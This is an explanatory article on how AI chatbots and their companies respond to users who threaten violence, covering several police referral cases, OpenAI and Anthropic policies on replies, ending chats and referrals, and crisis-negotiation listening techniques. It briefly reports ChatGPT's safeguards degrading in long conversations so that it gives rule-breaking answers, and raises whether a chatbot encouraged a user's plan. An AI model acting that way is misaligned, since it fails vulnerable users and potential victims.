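# Crisis negotiation and AI: how a chatbot should talk with someone who threatens violence

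## Who threatens violence to a chatbot, and who can act on it

Crisis negotiation is the police practice of talking with a person who threatens violence or suicide, to end the episode without injury. Negotiators listen, build rapport (a relationship in which the person trusts the negotiator enough to consider what they say), play for time and avoid ultimatums. Police forces developed the practice for sieges and hostage-takings, and now use it mostly with people in a personal crisis.

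People tell chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude that they want to hurt or kill someone. It isn't obvious that a chatbot should reply as a crisis negotiator would. It can continue the conversation for as long as the person keeps typing, but it can't see them or send anyone to them.

### The Lee County case

A 30-year-old woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, allegedly typed to Claude at 5:10 a.m. on 26 September 2026, "I'm going to shoot up the sheriff's right the [expletive] now." At 1:07 the next morning, she allegedly wrote "This is 100% last chance I'm done", added that she had got a new gun that day, and swore at an unnamed "you". The wording and times come from *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’* (Dellinger, 2026), which relied on a local outlet's account of the arrest report.

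Investigators wrote in that report that Anthropic's platform monitors chats for key phrases and threatening content. These statements were severe enough to go to a human review team, which told the police. *'You are never truly anonymous'* (Constantin, 2026) recounts that deputies detained the woman at her home without incident. Court records list a felony charge filed on 30 September. The court appointed a public defender and set her arraignment for 2 November. The sheriff told a local station that the woman said she used AI like a "diary".

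The word "diary" could matter in court. According to TechSpot's *Florida woman used Claude as a diary* (2026), the Florida statute covers written threats only if another person may view them, and a diary is usually private.

Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026) notes that the account of the messages being flagged, reviewed and reported comes from the arrest report, and that Anthropic has not confirmed it. The press coverage quotes the woman but not Claude. The case therefore leaves open what Claude should have replied at 5:10, when it had one furious sentence and no mention yet of a new gun. It also leaves open whom Anthropic should have told, and after which message.

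Downing (2026), in *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office*, counted the case as at least the third such conversation to reach police since August. The true number is far higher. OpenAI alone made more than 200 referrals (reports of users to the police on a company's own initiative) between July and September 2026, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, though the company gave no baseline for comparison. Anthropic's comparable number is unknown because its report on government requests leaves out the referrals it makes itself, according to a passage from Tom's Hardware in Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026).

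### What people say

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists the ways users talk about violence: fictional, historical, political, personal, or potentially dangerous. People writing fiction or studying history don't need crisis negotiation. The remaining talk, in which a real speaker mentions harm to a real person, falls roughly into six kinds. The examples here are invented.

| Kind | Example | What the words leave open |
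| --- | --- | --- |
| Venting | "My boss did it again. I could strangle him." | Whether the anger will outlast the evening |
| Unwanted violent thoughts | "I keep picturing hurting my baby and it makes me feel sick." | How long this has gone on, and whether the speaker has any help |
| Conditional threat | "If she takes the kids on Friday, she'll regret it." | What the speaker would do, and whether Friday will bring it about |
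| Stated plan | "I've decided. I'll be waiting for him when he finishes work on Thursday." | How much of it is true |
| Request for help with an attack | "Tell me how to hurt someone and get away with it." | Whether the speaker means it, is joking, or is writing a thriller |
| Violence about to happen | "I'm outside his house and I've got the gun with me." | Whether the speaker is really there |

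Unwanted thoughts of violence can sound worse than any other kind of message to someone unfamiliar with them. Many people have sudden images of harming someone they love, and in obsessive-compulsive disorder the images keep coming back. They horrify the person, who may hide the kitchen knives or refuse to be alone with a child. A filter that looks for alarming words would rate a message about these images as high risk, but the message is very weak evidence of coming violence, and a reply that treats it as a confession could do real damage.

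A stated plan can be partly false and still matter. In March 2026 a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida told ChatGPT that he would kill his ex-girlfriend by the end of the month. *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026), a report in the Korean outlet iNews24, describes how he had noted down her hobbies and the places she went, and spoke of waiting for her, shooting her if she rejected him, and then killing himself. He also claimed to have bought several guns, but his defence lawyer later said that he owned none. According to The Daily Wire, he was also harassing the woman in real life, and she had blocked him. He pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation. If the lawyer was right, the man had invented the guns but was really fixated on the woman, and ChatGPT had no way to tell which part was true.

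Requests are no easier to interpret. The Space Coast Rocket's *13-Year-Old Arrested After Asking ChatGPT a Chilling Question at School* describes a pupil in Volusia County, Florida, who typed "How to kill my friend in the middle of class" on a school computer. The message is worded as a request for help with an attack, but a 13-year-old might also type it when annoyed with a friend or to make the friend laugh.

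The Lee County messages fit at least four rows of the table. Taken literally, "right now" at 5:10 means imminent violence, but the woman was still typing to Claude twenty hours later. "Last chance" sounds like a conditional threat, but it is unclear whose chance it was, or to do what, and "you" could have been the sheriff, Claude or nobody in particular. A new gun might be part of a plan. If she meant "diary" honestly, the whole exchange belongs under venting. People also say "I'm done" when they are thinking of suicide, a possibility that the table leaves out and that someone sitting across from her could have asked about.

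The public record gives a poor picture of who threatens violence to a chatbot. It includes a woman awake at one in the morning, an analyst at an investment bank and a schoolchild, whose main similarity is that somebody reported them. Users rarely make the news if nobody flagged them, or if a reviewer read their messages and decided not to act, unless violence follows.

### Who reads the conversation

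A threat typed to a chatbot may reach up to four parties: the model that replies, an automated classifier, a human reviewer and the police. Each can do more about the threat than the one before it, but tends to know less about the conversation.

The model gets the text first, and only the model can answer within seconds. It has the whole exchange, including any change of tone. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes updates meant to help ChatGPT recognise risk that emerges gradually. But the model usually lacks the user's legal name and address. It can't check a claim about a gun, hear that the speaker is drunk, or tell whether the person under threat is in the next room. In an ordinary chat it can ask a question, refuse a request or suggest a crisis line, and some products let it end the chat, but it normally can't phone anyone.

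A classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, covers far more conversations than any staff could read, but it can only raise a flag. OpenAI runs several such tools, including reasoning models and blocklists, and concedes that they may pick up signals of concern "without fully capturing intent or nuance". Unlike the chatbot, a classifier can't ask the user for more information.

Flagged conversations go to a human reviewer, who looks at the surrounding messages and the user's behaviour over time. The reviewer can dismiss the case, ban the account, or refer the case for closer investigation, which may lead to a call to the police. The company typically also holds account details that help officers find the user. In Lee County the reviewer judged the threat credible. OpenAI staff had reviewed flagged chats from the person who carried out the February 2026 mass shooting in Tumbler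 Ridge, British Columbia, months before the attack (Wilkins, 2026, *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*), but the company did not alert the police because, TechSpot reports, the chats fell short of its threshold.

OpenAI has few reviewers. Its *Helping people when they need it most* mentions "a small team", and Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing material in millions of messages. One woman who did this work felt as though she read people's diaries for a living, and the Lee County user described her own chats in a similar way. OpenAI's description of its process includes no step at which a reviewer talks to the user or sends a judgement back to the model in time to shape its next reply.

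Police officers, unlike anyone earlier in the chain, can establish who the user is, check records, speak to the person under threat and knock on the user's door. But they see the conversation last, and sometimes only half of it. In the analyst's case, OpenAI gave federal agents two months of chat logs, which they passed to the local sheriff's office. The logs contained his messages but not ChatGPT's replies. According to a Palm Beach Post report quoted by The Daily Wire, a deputy who read them saw a pattern of rehearsal and planning where a more relaxed reader might have seen venting. The deputy may well have been right, but without the replies nobody can tell whether ChatGPT calmed the man down, encouraged him, or drew the plan out of him with sympathetic questions.

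Sometimes a third party also monitors the conversation. Many Florida school districts run monitoring software called Gaggle on pupils' activity. In the Volusia County classroom, it sent an alert to the officer assigned to the school.

### Three professions that already do this

*Crisis negotiators* are police officers who talk with someone on a bridge, behind a locked door or holding a hostage. The New York police set up an early dedicated team in the 1970s, and the FBI later taught a method built on patient listening. A negotiator works with colleagues who pass notes and gather background, while other officers keep the person from leaving or reaching new victims. Police call this containment, and it gives the negotiator time to be patient. A chatbot can be patient too, but it can't stop its user from closing the app and going out. The user did start the conversation, though, whereas a negotiator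 often has to persuade a frightened person to pick up the phone.

*Threat assessors* work for schools, employers, police forces and bodies such as the US Secret Service. They try to judge whether someone is moving towards violence, and then manage the case to prevent it. Their basic distinction is between making a threat (saying one will do harm) and posing one (being on course to do it), since a person may do either without the other. An assessor can take days or weeks over a case, collecting records and interviewing relatives, colleagues and often the person concerned. A chatbot has to reply straight away, and its only source is the user, who may be lying or drunk.

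*Clinicians with a duty to protect* are therapists and psychiatrists whose patients tell them about violent intentions. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient presents a serious danger to someone else must take reasonable care to protect that person. Many other US states adopted some version of the rule. Clinicians come closest to the chatbot's position, because people confide in them privately and at length. But a clinician knows the patient's name and history, can arrange a hospital admission, and normally explains at the start that confidentiality has limits. Chatbot companies put their limits in a privacy policy, which someone who thinks of the chat as a diary has probably not absorbed.

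A negotiator tries to end an episode, an assessor to judge and manage a person over time, and a clinician to treat a patient without abandoning a potential victim. A chatbot works under different conditions from all three, which is a reason not to copy any one of them wholesale.

### Four answers

People who have thought about such threats tend to favor one of four responses, some of which can be combined. A company can warn the police while its model keeps talking to the user, but a model that has ended the chat can't then ask about a gun.

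- **Keep talking.** Treat the 5:10 message as a negotiator would. Acknowledge the anger, ask what happened, and stretch out the time between the impulse and any act. The bet is that a person who is still typing isn't shooting anyone, and may calm down.
- **Judge the danger first.** Find out whether the woman poses a threat or has only made one, and let that decide everything else. Whether she has a gun, and what "last chance" refers to, would come before any attempt to soothe her.
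- **End the conversation.** Refuse to go on, perhaps after giving the number of a crisis line. A program that can't verify anything may do more harm by playing counsellor, or by keeping a violent fantasy company, than by stopping.
- **Warn others.** Tell someone who can act, whether that is a company reviewer, the police or the person under threat. In Lee County Anthropic's reviewers took this course, and deputies found the woman before anyone came to harm. Nobody can say whether anyone would have come to harm otherwise.

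## What AI companies tell their models to do, and when they call the police

An AI company needs one set of rules for how its model replies to users who threaten violence and another for when staff refer those users to the police. The model applies the reply rules to every message within seconds, while staff later apply the referral rules to the few conversations that reach them. The two sets of rules don't have to be consistent. ChatGPT could be gently asking a user what happened at work while, out of the user's sight, a reviewer prepares a file on them for the local sheriff.

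OpenAI and Anthropic have both referred users to the police, and their published rules differ most on when a model may end the chat. In outline, as of early December 2026:

| | OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Anthropic (Claude) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The reply | Refuse help with violence, stay calm, point to real-world help | Refuse help with violence, give emergency information when a life is at risk |
| Ending the chat | Allowed when a user seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming someone | Last resort only, and not when someone may be at imminent risk |
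| Calling the police | On an "imminent and credible" risk to others | Happens, but on no published threshold |
| Referrals disclosed | More than 200 in July to September 2026 | No total; the press has described two cases in detail |

### What the model should say

OpenAI told the public what ChatGPT should say to suicidal users well before it said much about homicidal ones. In its August 2025 post *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI said ChatGPT should withhold self-harm instructions, acknowledge the person's feelings and direct them to the 988 crisis line in the US or Samaritans in the UK. For users who plan to hurt someone else, OpenAI explained who would review their conversations but not how ChatGPT should reply in the meantime.

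In the 2025 versions of the Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave, OpenAI told models to respond calmly to a user who claims to be about to hurt someone, try to de-escalate, and point to emergency services. It also told them not to search for harms that a user only hints at, and not to deceive or manipulate a user to prevent harm, so ChatGPT may not stall an angry user with a false promise.

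OpenAI's later statements deal mostly with what information ChatGPT may give. Under the April 2026 policy, ChatGPT should refuse to provide instructions, tactics or planning that could enable violence, but it may answer neutral questions about violence without operational detail. The policy's passage on de-escalation again concerns people in distress or at risk of self-harm. O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, applied de-escalation more broadly in a letter to Canada's AI minister. She wrote that OpenAI's models should emphasise de-escalation and user safety with people who are in distress or "pursuing prohibited behavior", which presumably includes people threatening to kill. She also promised that ChatGPT would direct users to helplines in their country or region.

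OpenAI's posts give fairly little guidance on what the model should say. They don't cover whether to ask about the gun or about what happens on Friday, which a negotiator would want to know.

OpenAI has also conceded that its safeguards work less well in long conversations, where parts of the safety training may degrade. It gave the example of a suicidal user who is first referred to the right hotline but, many messages later, gets an answer that breaks the rules. The same weakness would matter for someone like the Florida analyst, whose chat logs covered two months. In May 2026 OpenAI introduced "safety summaries", which *OpenAI Updates ChatGPT for Context-Aware Safety in Sensitive Talks* (Baruo, 2026) describes as short factual notes that help ChatGPT take account of earlier interactions. With such a note, a threat could still affect ChatGPT's replies days later.

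On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced further restrictions in a post that Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) describes in detail. When a user's recent chats show warning signs of violence, ChatGPT will be more cautious with information that someone could misuse. It will not give anyone, whatever their age or reason for asking, a reconstruction of a past mass attack that includes the weapons and how the attacker obtained them. This will frustrate some historians and crime writers, but they can still ask how an attack affected its victims or how to spot warning signs, according to Constantin's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (2026). ChatGPT will also withhold practical information about weapons and security systems from teenagers, even those who show no sign of violent intent, though it may still help them calm a conflict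 or reach an adult they trust.

Anthropic sets out how Claude should behave in a document it calls a constitution. Under the January 2026 version, Claude should point users to emergency services or basic safety information whenever a life is at risk, even if the business that built a product on Claude has told it to stick to other subjects. One of the document's examples comes close to a threat. Claude should help a user who asks how to whittle a knife, but should refuse if the user wants to know how to whittle one in order to kill a sister. Claude may also address the stated wish to kill her, and may stay wary for the rest of the conversation even if the user claims to have been joking.

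The example allows a conversation about the sister but doesn't require one. A Claude model could refuse in a single line or ask what the sister had done and still be within the rules, though only asking would resemble crisis negotiation.

### Whether the model may end the chat

In August 2025, Anthropic gave Claude the ability to end conversations. The company was exploring whether AI models might have welfare of their own, and it wanted an easy way for Claude to leave abusive exchanges in case they do. The decision had little to do with public safety. In Anthropic's tests before release, Claude Opus 4 had shown a consistent aversion to harm, along with apparent distress when users kept pressing for harmful content.

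Anthropic lets Claude end a chat, but directs it not to when the user might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. In every other case, Claude should end a chat only as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect the user have failed, or when the user asks it to. The user can then start a new chat immediately or edit an earlier message and continue from there.

"Might be" is a low threshold, and read literally, it covers the Lee County woman's message at 5:10, so Claude should have stayed in that conversation. Anthropic still displayed the same wording in November 2026, but the announcement names only Opus 4 and 4.1. The newer models Anthropic has since released probably work under the same instruction, though the announcement doesn't confirm this.

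OpenAI took the opposite approach in October 2026. Under its new rule, ChatGPT can close a chat by itself if the user seems fixated on violence or on doing somebody serious harm. If it ends several chats for that reason, OpenAI may pause the account. Bot Mutiny's account of OpenAI's post mentions no exception for imminent danger and notes that OpenAI did not define the warning signs. OpenAI said it was still working out how to recognise them reliably and when to step in.

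So the two companies could treat the same person in opposite ways. A single furious sentence probably isn't fixation, but it might well be fixation if the user is still making threats twenty hours later and has a new gun. ChatGPT might then end the chat when Anthropic most clearly instructs Claude to stay.

OpenAI said on 30 October that the new safeguards would begin rolling out within weeks. By mid-November, its help page on account warnings covered temporary safety suspensions, which users can appeal through a link in the notification email. The page also linked to an article on why ChatGPT had ended a user's conversation "over concerns about violence". OpenAI would have little reason to publish that article before ChatGPT could end chats, so the feature has probably reached at least some users. OpenAI's announcement gave no count of chats ended or accounts paused.

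### Tumbler Ridge

The case that did most to change OpenAI's referral rules began in June 2025, when an automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of a person in British Columbia. Human reviewers decided that the user had broken OpenAI's usage policy, and OpenAI banned the account. The reviewers also considered whether to tell the police, but O’Leary wrote that the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral.

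According to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, a Canadian research centre, OpenAI's systems flagged the conversations several times that month. Employees debated whether to refer the case to Canadian police, and the company's leadership decided against it.

On 10 February 2026 the same person killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge. After the authorities released the perpetrator's name, OpenAI found that the perpetrator had used a second ChatGPT account, which the company's system for spotting returning banned users had missed. OpenAI then passed the second account to the police. O'Leary did not tell the minister what the account contained.

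The second account shows how little a ban can achieve without a referral. The ban blocked one ChatGPT login, but OpenAI's reviewers also lost sight of the account they had been watching, and nobody outside the company knew there was anything to watch. The reviewers might have seen more if they had left the account open, but they would also have let someone they considered dangerous enough to ban keep using the product. A referral would have avoided that choice, though nobody can tell what the police would have done with it eight months before the attack.

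It's easy to be unfair to the reviewers, because the public doesn't know how many other accounts looked the same in June 2025, and most of their users have presumably not killed anyone. But OpenAI did not defend the old decision for long. Canadian ministers met the company on 24 February, and two days later O'Leary wrote that under its revised rules OpenAI would now refer the same account to the police.

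O'Leary wrote in her letter that OpenAI had brought in mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts to refine its referral criteria "several months ago", so that work began before the shooting. If the looser criteria were also in force by then, nobody applied them to this account, which OpenAI had already banned under the stricter ones. She didn't give a precise date for the new criteria, so they may have taken effect later. Either way, a company that lowers its threshold still has old cases that it judged by the higher one. O'Leary's commitments to Canada included a direct line to Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic checks on the thresholds of the automated systems, but she did not mention reviewing old bans.

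### How OpenAI's threshold moved

In August 2025, OpenAI told users that it "may refer" a case to police if reviewers found "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". Two months earlier, it had decided against a referral in the Tumbler Ridge case. The company said it would not refer people at risk of harming only themselves, out of respect for their privacy. A message such as "I'm done" could therefore lead to a police visit or a crisis-line number, depending on how a reviewer read it.

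Many users had not realised that anyone might read their chats. Futurism asked how OpenAI would locate users and guard against swatting, in which someone impersonates another person and makes threats so that armed police go to that person's home. A reviewer who sees only text and account details may find a swatter's messages at least as convincing as a real threat, since the swatter wants the police to believe them.

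The April 2026 policy came out three days after TechCrunch reported that OpenAI's chief executive had apologised to the people of Tumbler Ridge. It made small but important changes to the wording of the earlier rule. OpenAI replaced "may refer" with "notify", writing that it notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Reviewers in June 2025 had looked for imminent planning, but they now had to look for imminent risk, which can exist even when the conversation contains no plan.

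The policy also made public the flexibility that O'Leary had described to the minister. A user doesn't have to mention a target, a means or a time for OpenAI to make a referral. This is sensible, since people who intend violence have no reason to tell a chatbot all three, but it makes "imminent" hard to interpret. If the user hasn't given a time, the reviewer has to infer one from something else, such as the person's mood or a recent purchase. OpenAI gives its investigators "structured criteria" for the overall level of risk and has mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. But the policy doesn't set out the criteria, so an outsider can't tell whether two reviewers would reach the same decision about the same chat.

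OpenAI said in April that most of its enforcement, including bans for violence, involves only the company and the user. For cases where the company tells someone else, its policy lists the police, a teenager's parents and, for adults, a trusted contact the user chose in advance, but not the person under threat.

That omission is part of a lawsuit against OpenAI. The plaintiff, known as Doe, alleges that OpenAI deactivated a dangerous user's account in August 2025 and that human reviewers then restored it. According to Hoodline (2026), Doe sent the company a formal notice of abuse that November, with copies to the San Francisco police and the FBI. Doe says that OpenAI acknowledged the notice but neither followed it up nor warned the people named in the user's logs. According to the complaint, police arrested the user the following January on four felony charges, including assault with a deadly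 weapon and making a bomb threat. If Doe's allegations are true, human review failed in a different way from Tumbler Ridge, because the reviewers lifted a dangerous user's ban instead of keeping it.

### Two hundred referrals in a quarter

OpenAI reported more than 200 referrals between July and September 2026, or a little over two a day. This is the best figure available, but it supports very few conclusions. As Rijo noted, OpenAI didn't state which countries the referrals went to, how many concerned a named person, how many led to an arrest, or how the total compared with any earlier quarter. The obvious question after Tumbler Ridge is how much the new criteria raised the number of referrals, and answering it would require the figure for the same months of 2025.

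OpenAI said the referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots", and linked to two news stories in support. One was about a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida. The other was about a 36-year-old farmer in Espírito Santo, Brazil, who had allegedly spent two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, the FBI told Brazil's Ministry of Justice, and the man spent 54 days in custody. He was released in August with an electronic bracelet and an order to keep away from his son.

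The Brazilian case may be a rescue, but the man denies guilt and no court had settled the matter when Rijo wrote. His lawyer objects that OpenAI gave investigators the man's messages without ChatGPT's replies. The sheriff's file on the Florida analyst also lacked the replies. Those replies would show, among other things, whether ChatGPT had followed OpenAI's rules for how it should respond.

OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months, with the first due in early 2027 and covering the second half of 2026. It will explain how OpenAI detects and responds to violence, give anonymised examples and include what the company calls relevant data. Rijo points out that OpenAI has not committed to publishing referral counts by country, account bans or the number of chats that ChatGPT ends. OpenAI could keep every promise in the October post and still leave out the number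 of referrals that turned out to be mistakes, which readers would need to judge the threshold.

### Anthropic and the man with the AR-15

What is known about Anthropic's practice comes mainly from two police files. Lee County was the later one. In August 2026, on a Friday afternoon, a Claude user in the San Francisco case claimed to have bought an AR-15 rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, retells the case from a police report that The San Francisco Standard obtained. Anthropic banned the account and notified the San Francisco police at nine the following Tuesday morning, telling officers that the man intended to kill the company's employees. The man told the Standard that he had been joking. By 4 September the police had neither arrested nor charged him. (Common Dreams puts the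 call to the police in the previous year, which doesn't fit the rest of the record.)

A spokesperson told the Standard that this was Anthropic's "safeguards process working as intended". That may be true, but the gap between Friday and Tuesday is puzzling. If a reviewer thought on Friday that the man was about to attack, more than three days was far too long to wait. If nobody read the messages until Tuesday, the process is too slow for anything urgent. Or Anthropic may report serious threats even when it sees no sign that the user will act soon. The public facts fit all three explanations, because Anthropic has published no threshold for reporting.

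The case is also unusual because Anthropic was the target of the threat it was reading. It had good reason to be nervous. Brinsa, citing press reports, writes that days after the messages, security guards stopped a man in the company's lobby who said that an executive would be killed. Because it had a stake in the outcome, Anthropic may have responded faster and more seriously than it would in a more ordinary case, such as a user threatening an ex-girlfriend. The Lee County case, where the target was a sheriff's office on the other side of the country, is better evidence that Anthropic also reports threats against strangers.

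According to The American Prospect, Anthropic cited internal policy in refusing to show San Francisco police the man's messages, so officers had to rely on the company's summary. The Lee County arrest report quotes the user's messages with their times, so somebody evidently gave deputies the text. It is unclear why police got the text in Florida but only a summary in California. The difference matters a good deal to the person reported, because an officer who reads "in his sights" in context may take it as a bad joke, but has no reason to suspect one if the company says only that a man plans to kill its staff.

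Anthropic told The Wall Street Journal in July that it tracks concerning behaviour over time through a "person-of-interest process" to catch escalating patterns early. The Journal reported that the company's security staff were already tracking several people who featured in incidents it took to the police. This is a form of threat assessment, because it follows a person over time instead of judging a single message. It is unclear from the statement whether the process covers every Claude user who threatens somebody or only people who threaten Anthropic.

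Anthropic publishes reports on its Transparency Hub every six months about government requests for user data. The requests include emergency disclosure requests, which officers make when they believe a life is in danger. The reports do not cover referrals, in which the company itself alerts the police.

### Whether the model itself can alert anyone

Under the rules that OpenAI and Anthropic have published, a person rather than the model decides whether to call the police. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec forbade models to contact third parties such as the police on their own initiative, even to prevent harm. In its constitution of January 2026, Anthropic asked Claude to treat unauthorised reporting to outsiders as ruled out for now, on the grounds that Claude's judgement isn't yet good enough and that mistakes could do serious harm.

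The distinction between the model and its company is less clear to users, who may talk only to a chatbot and still end up with deputies at the door. The woman in Lee County may have had no idea that anyone else was involved. A negotiator would be wary of hiding something like this, because it could lose the person's trust. To be honest with an angry user, a model would have to explain that it can't call anyone but that its company might, and it couldn't say whether the company was about to.

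Teenagers' ChatGPT accounts come closest to alerting someone automatically. Parents who have linked their account to their child's don't see the conversations, but OpenAI may notify them in rare cases, when its systems and trained reviewers detect signs of acute distress. Since July 2026 it has also told them when it deactivates the child's account over violence (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off*). At the end of October OpenAI was still working on notices for milder cases, when it only pauses an account because the teenager keeps discussing violence. If those notices go out without human review, ChatGPT could trigger a message to a parent by ending a few chats, which would be about as close as a consumer model has come to alerting someone itself.

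Parents can't yet rely on ChatGPT's alerts. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026, testers set up more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent and talked explicitly about suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating. They received no alerts. Threats against a classmate may go through a different system, but if the alerts fail on suicide, the subject OpenAI has prepared for longest, there is little reason to assume they work on threats.

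### What the companies leave out

In the Anthropic cases, a system flagged something, a person read it and decided that it crossed a line, and somebody called the police. Brinsa could find no public description of any of these steps. He argues that Anthropic's policies set out what the company may do, but not who does it, how quickly, at what threshold, or what happens to conversations that fall below it. His complaint also applies beyond these cases.

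*AI Accomplices?* examines what Anthropic, Baidu and Meta tell the public about how their chatbots handle violent content. Susan Ariel Aaronson, a research professor at George Washington University, and Michael Moreno, a former researcher there, wrote the paper, which the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, published on 23 November 2026. Baidu's inclusion is useful because the debate has otherwise been almost entirely about American firms. Public documents can show that a company has not published a threshold for calling the police, but finding out whether it has one, and whether its reviewers follow it consistently, requires access to the case files.

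Some older technology companies have general rules that predate their chatbots. Google has long reserved the right to give information to a government agency when it reasonably believes that doing so can prevent a death or serious physical harm, and it lists bomb threats and school shootings as examples. Meta's rules on violent posts allow it to work with the police when it sees a genuine risk of physical harm. Users of Gemini or Meta AI can learn little from these rules about how a reviewer would judge a message like "she'll regret it".

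A company could publish its general test, its usual response time, the number of people it refers and the share of referrals that lead to no further action, without revealing much that would help someone avoid a review. It would be a mistake to demand a detailed list of the phrases that trigger a review, because the list would help people avoid one and wouldn't reassure an anxious parent who needs to know that their unwanted thoughts won't bring the police. OpenAI has published its general test and one quarterly count of referrals, and Anthropic has published less.

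Lawmakers and prosecutors are putting more pressure on AI companies. On 10 June 2026 Canada's government tabled Bill C-34, the first Canadian bill to put direct safety duties on AI chatbots, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Online Harms AI Audit*. On 3 December Prosecutors Against Gun Violence, a coalition of state and local prosecutors, wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies. AsiaOne's *US prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026) reports that the coalition wants stronger safeguards against people using chatbots to plan shootings. The letter came after AI chats were linked to the shooting in Canada and to suicides in Florida and Texas.

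## The case for keeping the person talking: how crisis negotiators work

OpenAI and Anthropic have published little about what their models should say to a person who threatens to kill someone. Police negotiators have trained for that conversation since 1973, and their first rule is to keep the person talking.

Negotiators keep the person talking because of how they understand a crisis. *Crisis (hostage) Negotiation* (Vecchi, Van Hasselt and Romano, 2005) describes a crisis as what happens when someone's ways of coping fail and their behaviour turns emotional and irrational. The negotiator's main purpose is to bring the person back to their normal level of functioning. Telling a man in that state that he'll go to prison does little good because he can't yet weigh it, though he may bring up prison himself a few hours later.

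### From hostage bargaining to crisis intervention

The New York Police Department used to give barricaded gunmen an ultimatum, which according to the television channel Oxygen was official practice for 130 years. In *Talk to Me*, a history for the NYPD, Conlon (2018) names three events that made the department reconsider, each of which the police handled by improvising: the Attica prison riot, the attack on the Munich Olympics, and the botched Brooklyn bank robbery behind the film *Dog Day Afternoon*.

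The attack at the Munich Olympics had the widest influence. In September 1972, members of Black September killed two of the Israeli team and took nine others hostage. The police were unprepared, their rescue plan failed, and all nine hostages died (Police Executive Research Forum [PERF], 2021).

Harvey Schlossberg, a New York detective and clinical psychologist, worked out an alternative with a lieutenant, Frank Bolz, in which police would surround the place, hold fire and talk. Schlossberg had to try it before the department had trained any negotiators. In January 1973, robbers in a Brooklyn sporting-goods shop fought a three-hour gun battle with police, in which one officer died, and took 11 people hostage. Schlossberg persuaded angry colleagues to wait, and nobody else died over the next two days. The gunmen gave up after the hostages broke through a wall and escaped over the roof, so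 talking didn't end the siege.

The first class of negotiators graduated in April 1973. Other forces copied the policy, which became known as "negotiate first". Louden (2019) reports that by 1999 most American police departments with at least 100 officers had adopted some version of it.

Early training treated the negotiator as a kind of trader. In a guide the FBI (1981) printed in its bulletin for police officers, Wayne Fuselier, an Air Force psychologist, discussed what police could bargain with. Food and soft drinks were fine, alcohol usually wasn't, and freedom for the hostage taker was controversial. If the hostage taker asked for sandwiches, officers should send in only sandwiches, because they could trade drinks later.

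This advice is of little use with someone who doesn't want anything. *Different Mindset* (Roush, 2002) reported FBI statistics on about 3,000 incidents, only 12 per cent of which involved hostages. Most took place in a home, were unplanned and often grew out of domestic trouble. The most common demand was "leave me alone" or "go away", which the police can't grant to an armed man or trade for anything. More people died in the non-hostage incidents than in hostage-takings.

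*Do Crisis Negotiators Practice What They Preach?* reports that in the early 1990s the FBI declared "hostage negotiation" a misnomer and police colleges began to teach crisis intervention and active listening. Call (2003), in *Negotiating Crises*, found that the first generation of negotiators thought of themselves as hostage negotiators and the next as crisis negotiators.

The later kind of practice is the relevant one for chatbots, because someone who tells Claude at five in the morning that they're going to shoot up the sheriff's office has no hostages and, unless "last chance" was a demand, isn't asking for anything.

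### The first step: active listening

The FBI teaches crisis negotiation using the Behavioral Change Stairway Model. Its five steps are active listening, empathy, rapport, influence and behavioural change, and each is meant to build on the ones before it.

Active listening is a set of verbal skills that show a speaker they have been heard. *The Aspirin of Crisis Negotiation* (Poorboy and Quinby, 2026) gives the FBI's list of eight, which trainees memorise as MOREPIES. The invented replies in the table below all answer a man who has just said, "My brother cheated me out of Dad's house. I'm going over there tonight and I'm going to kill him."

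| Skill | What the negotiator does | Invented reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimal encourager | Makes a brief sound or remark that invites more | "Uh-huh. Go on." |
| Open question | Asks something that "yes" or "no" can't answer | "What happened with the house?" |
| Mirroring (or reflecting) | Repeats the last or most important words | "Cheated you out of it?" |
| Naming emotions | Puts a tentative name to what the person seems to feel | "You sound furious, and hurt that it was your own brother." |
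| Paraphrasing | Gives the meaning back in the negotiator's own words | "Part of that house should have been yours, and he made sure you got nothing." |
| "I" statement | States the negotiator's own reaction without accusing | "I get worried when you talk about going there tonight, because I don't want anyone hurt." |
| Pause | Stays silent so that the person fills the gap | (Several seconds of silence after "kill him") |
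| Summary | Draws content and feeling together, usually later on | "You looked after your dad for two years, your brother got the house, and tonight it feels as if there's only one way to settle it. Is that right?" |

In these replies, the negotiator neither tells the man that killing is wrong nor agrees that his brother deserves it. The paraphrase comes closest to taking his side, and a careful negotiator might soften it to "the way you see it". The summary is better because "it feels as if" attributes the conclusion to him and leaves room for it to change.

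The replies also leave out the word "kill". LAPD's *Crisis Negotiations* (2023), a course outline for trainee negotiators, warns against words such as "shoot" and "kill", and against calling the person "buddy". It also rules out "I know exactly how you feel", because it isn't true.

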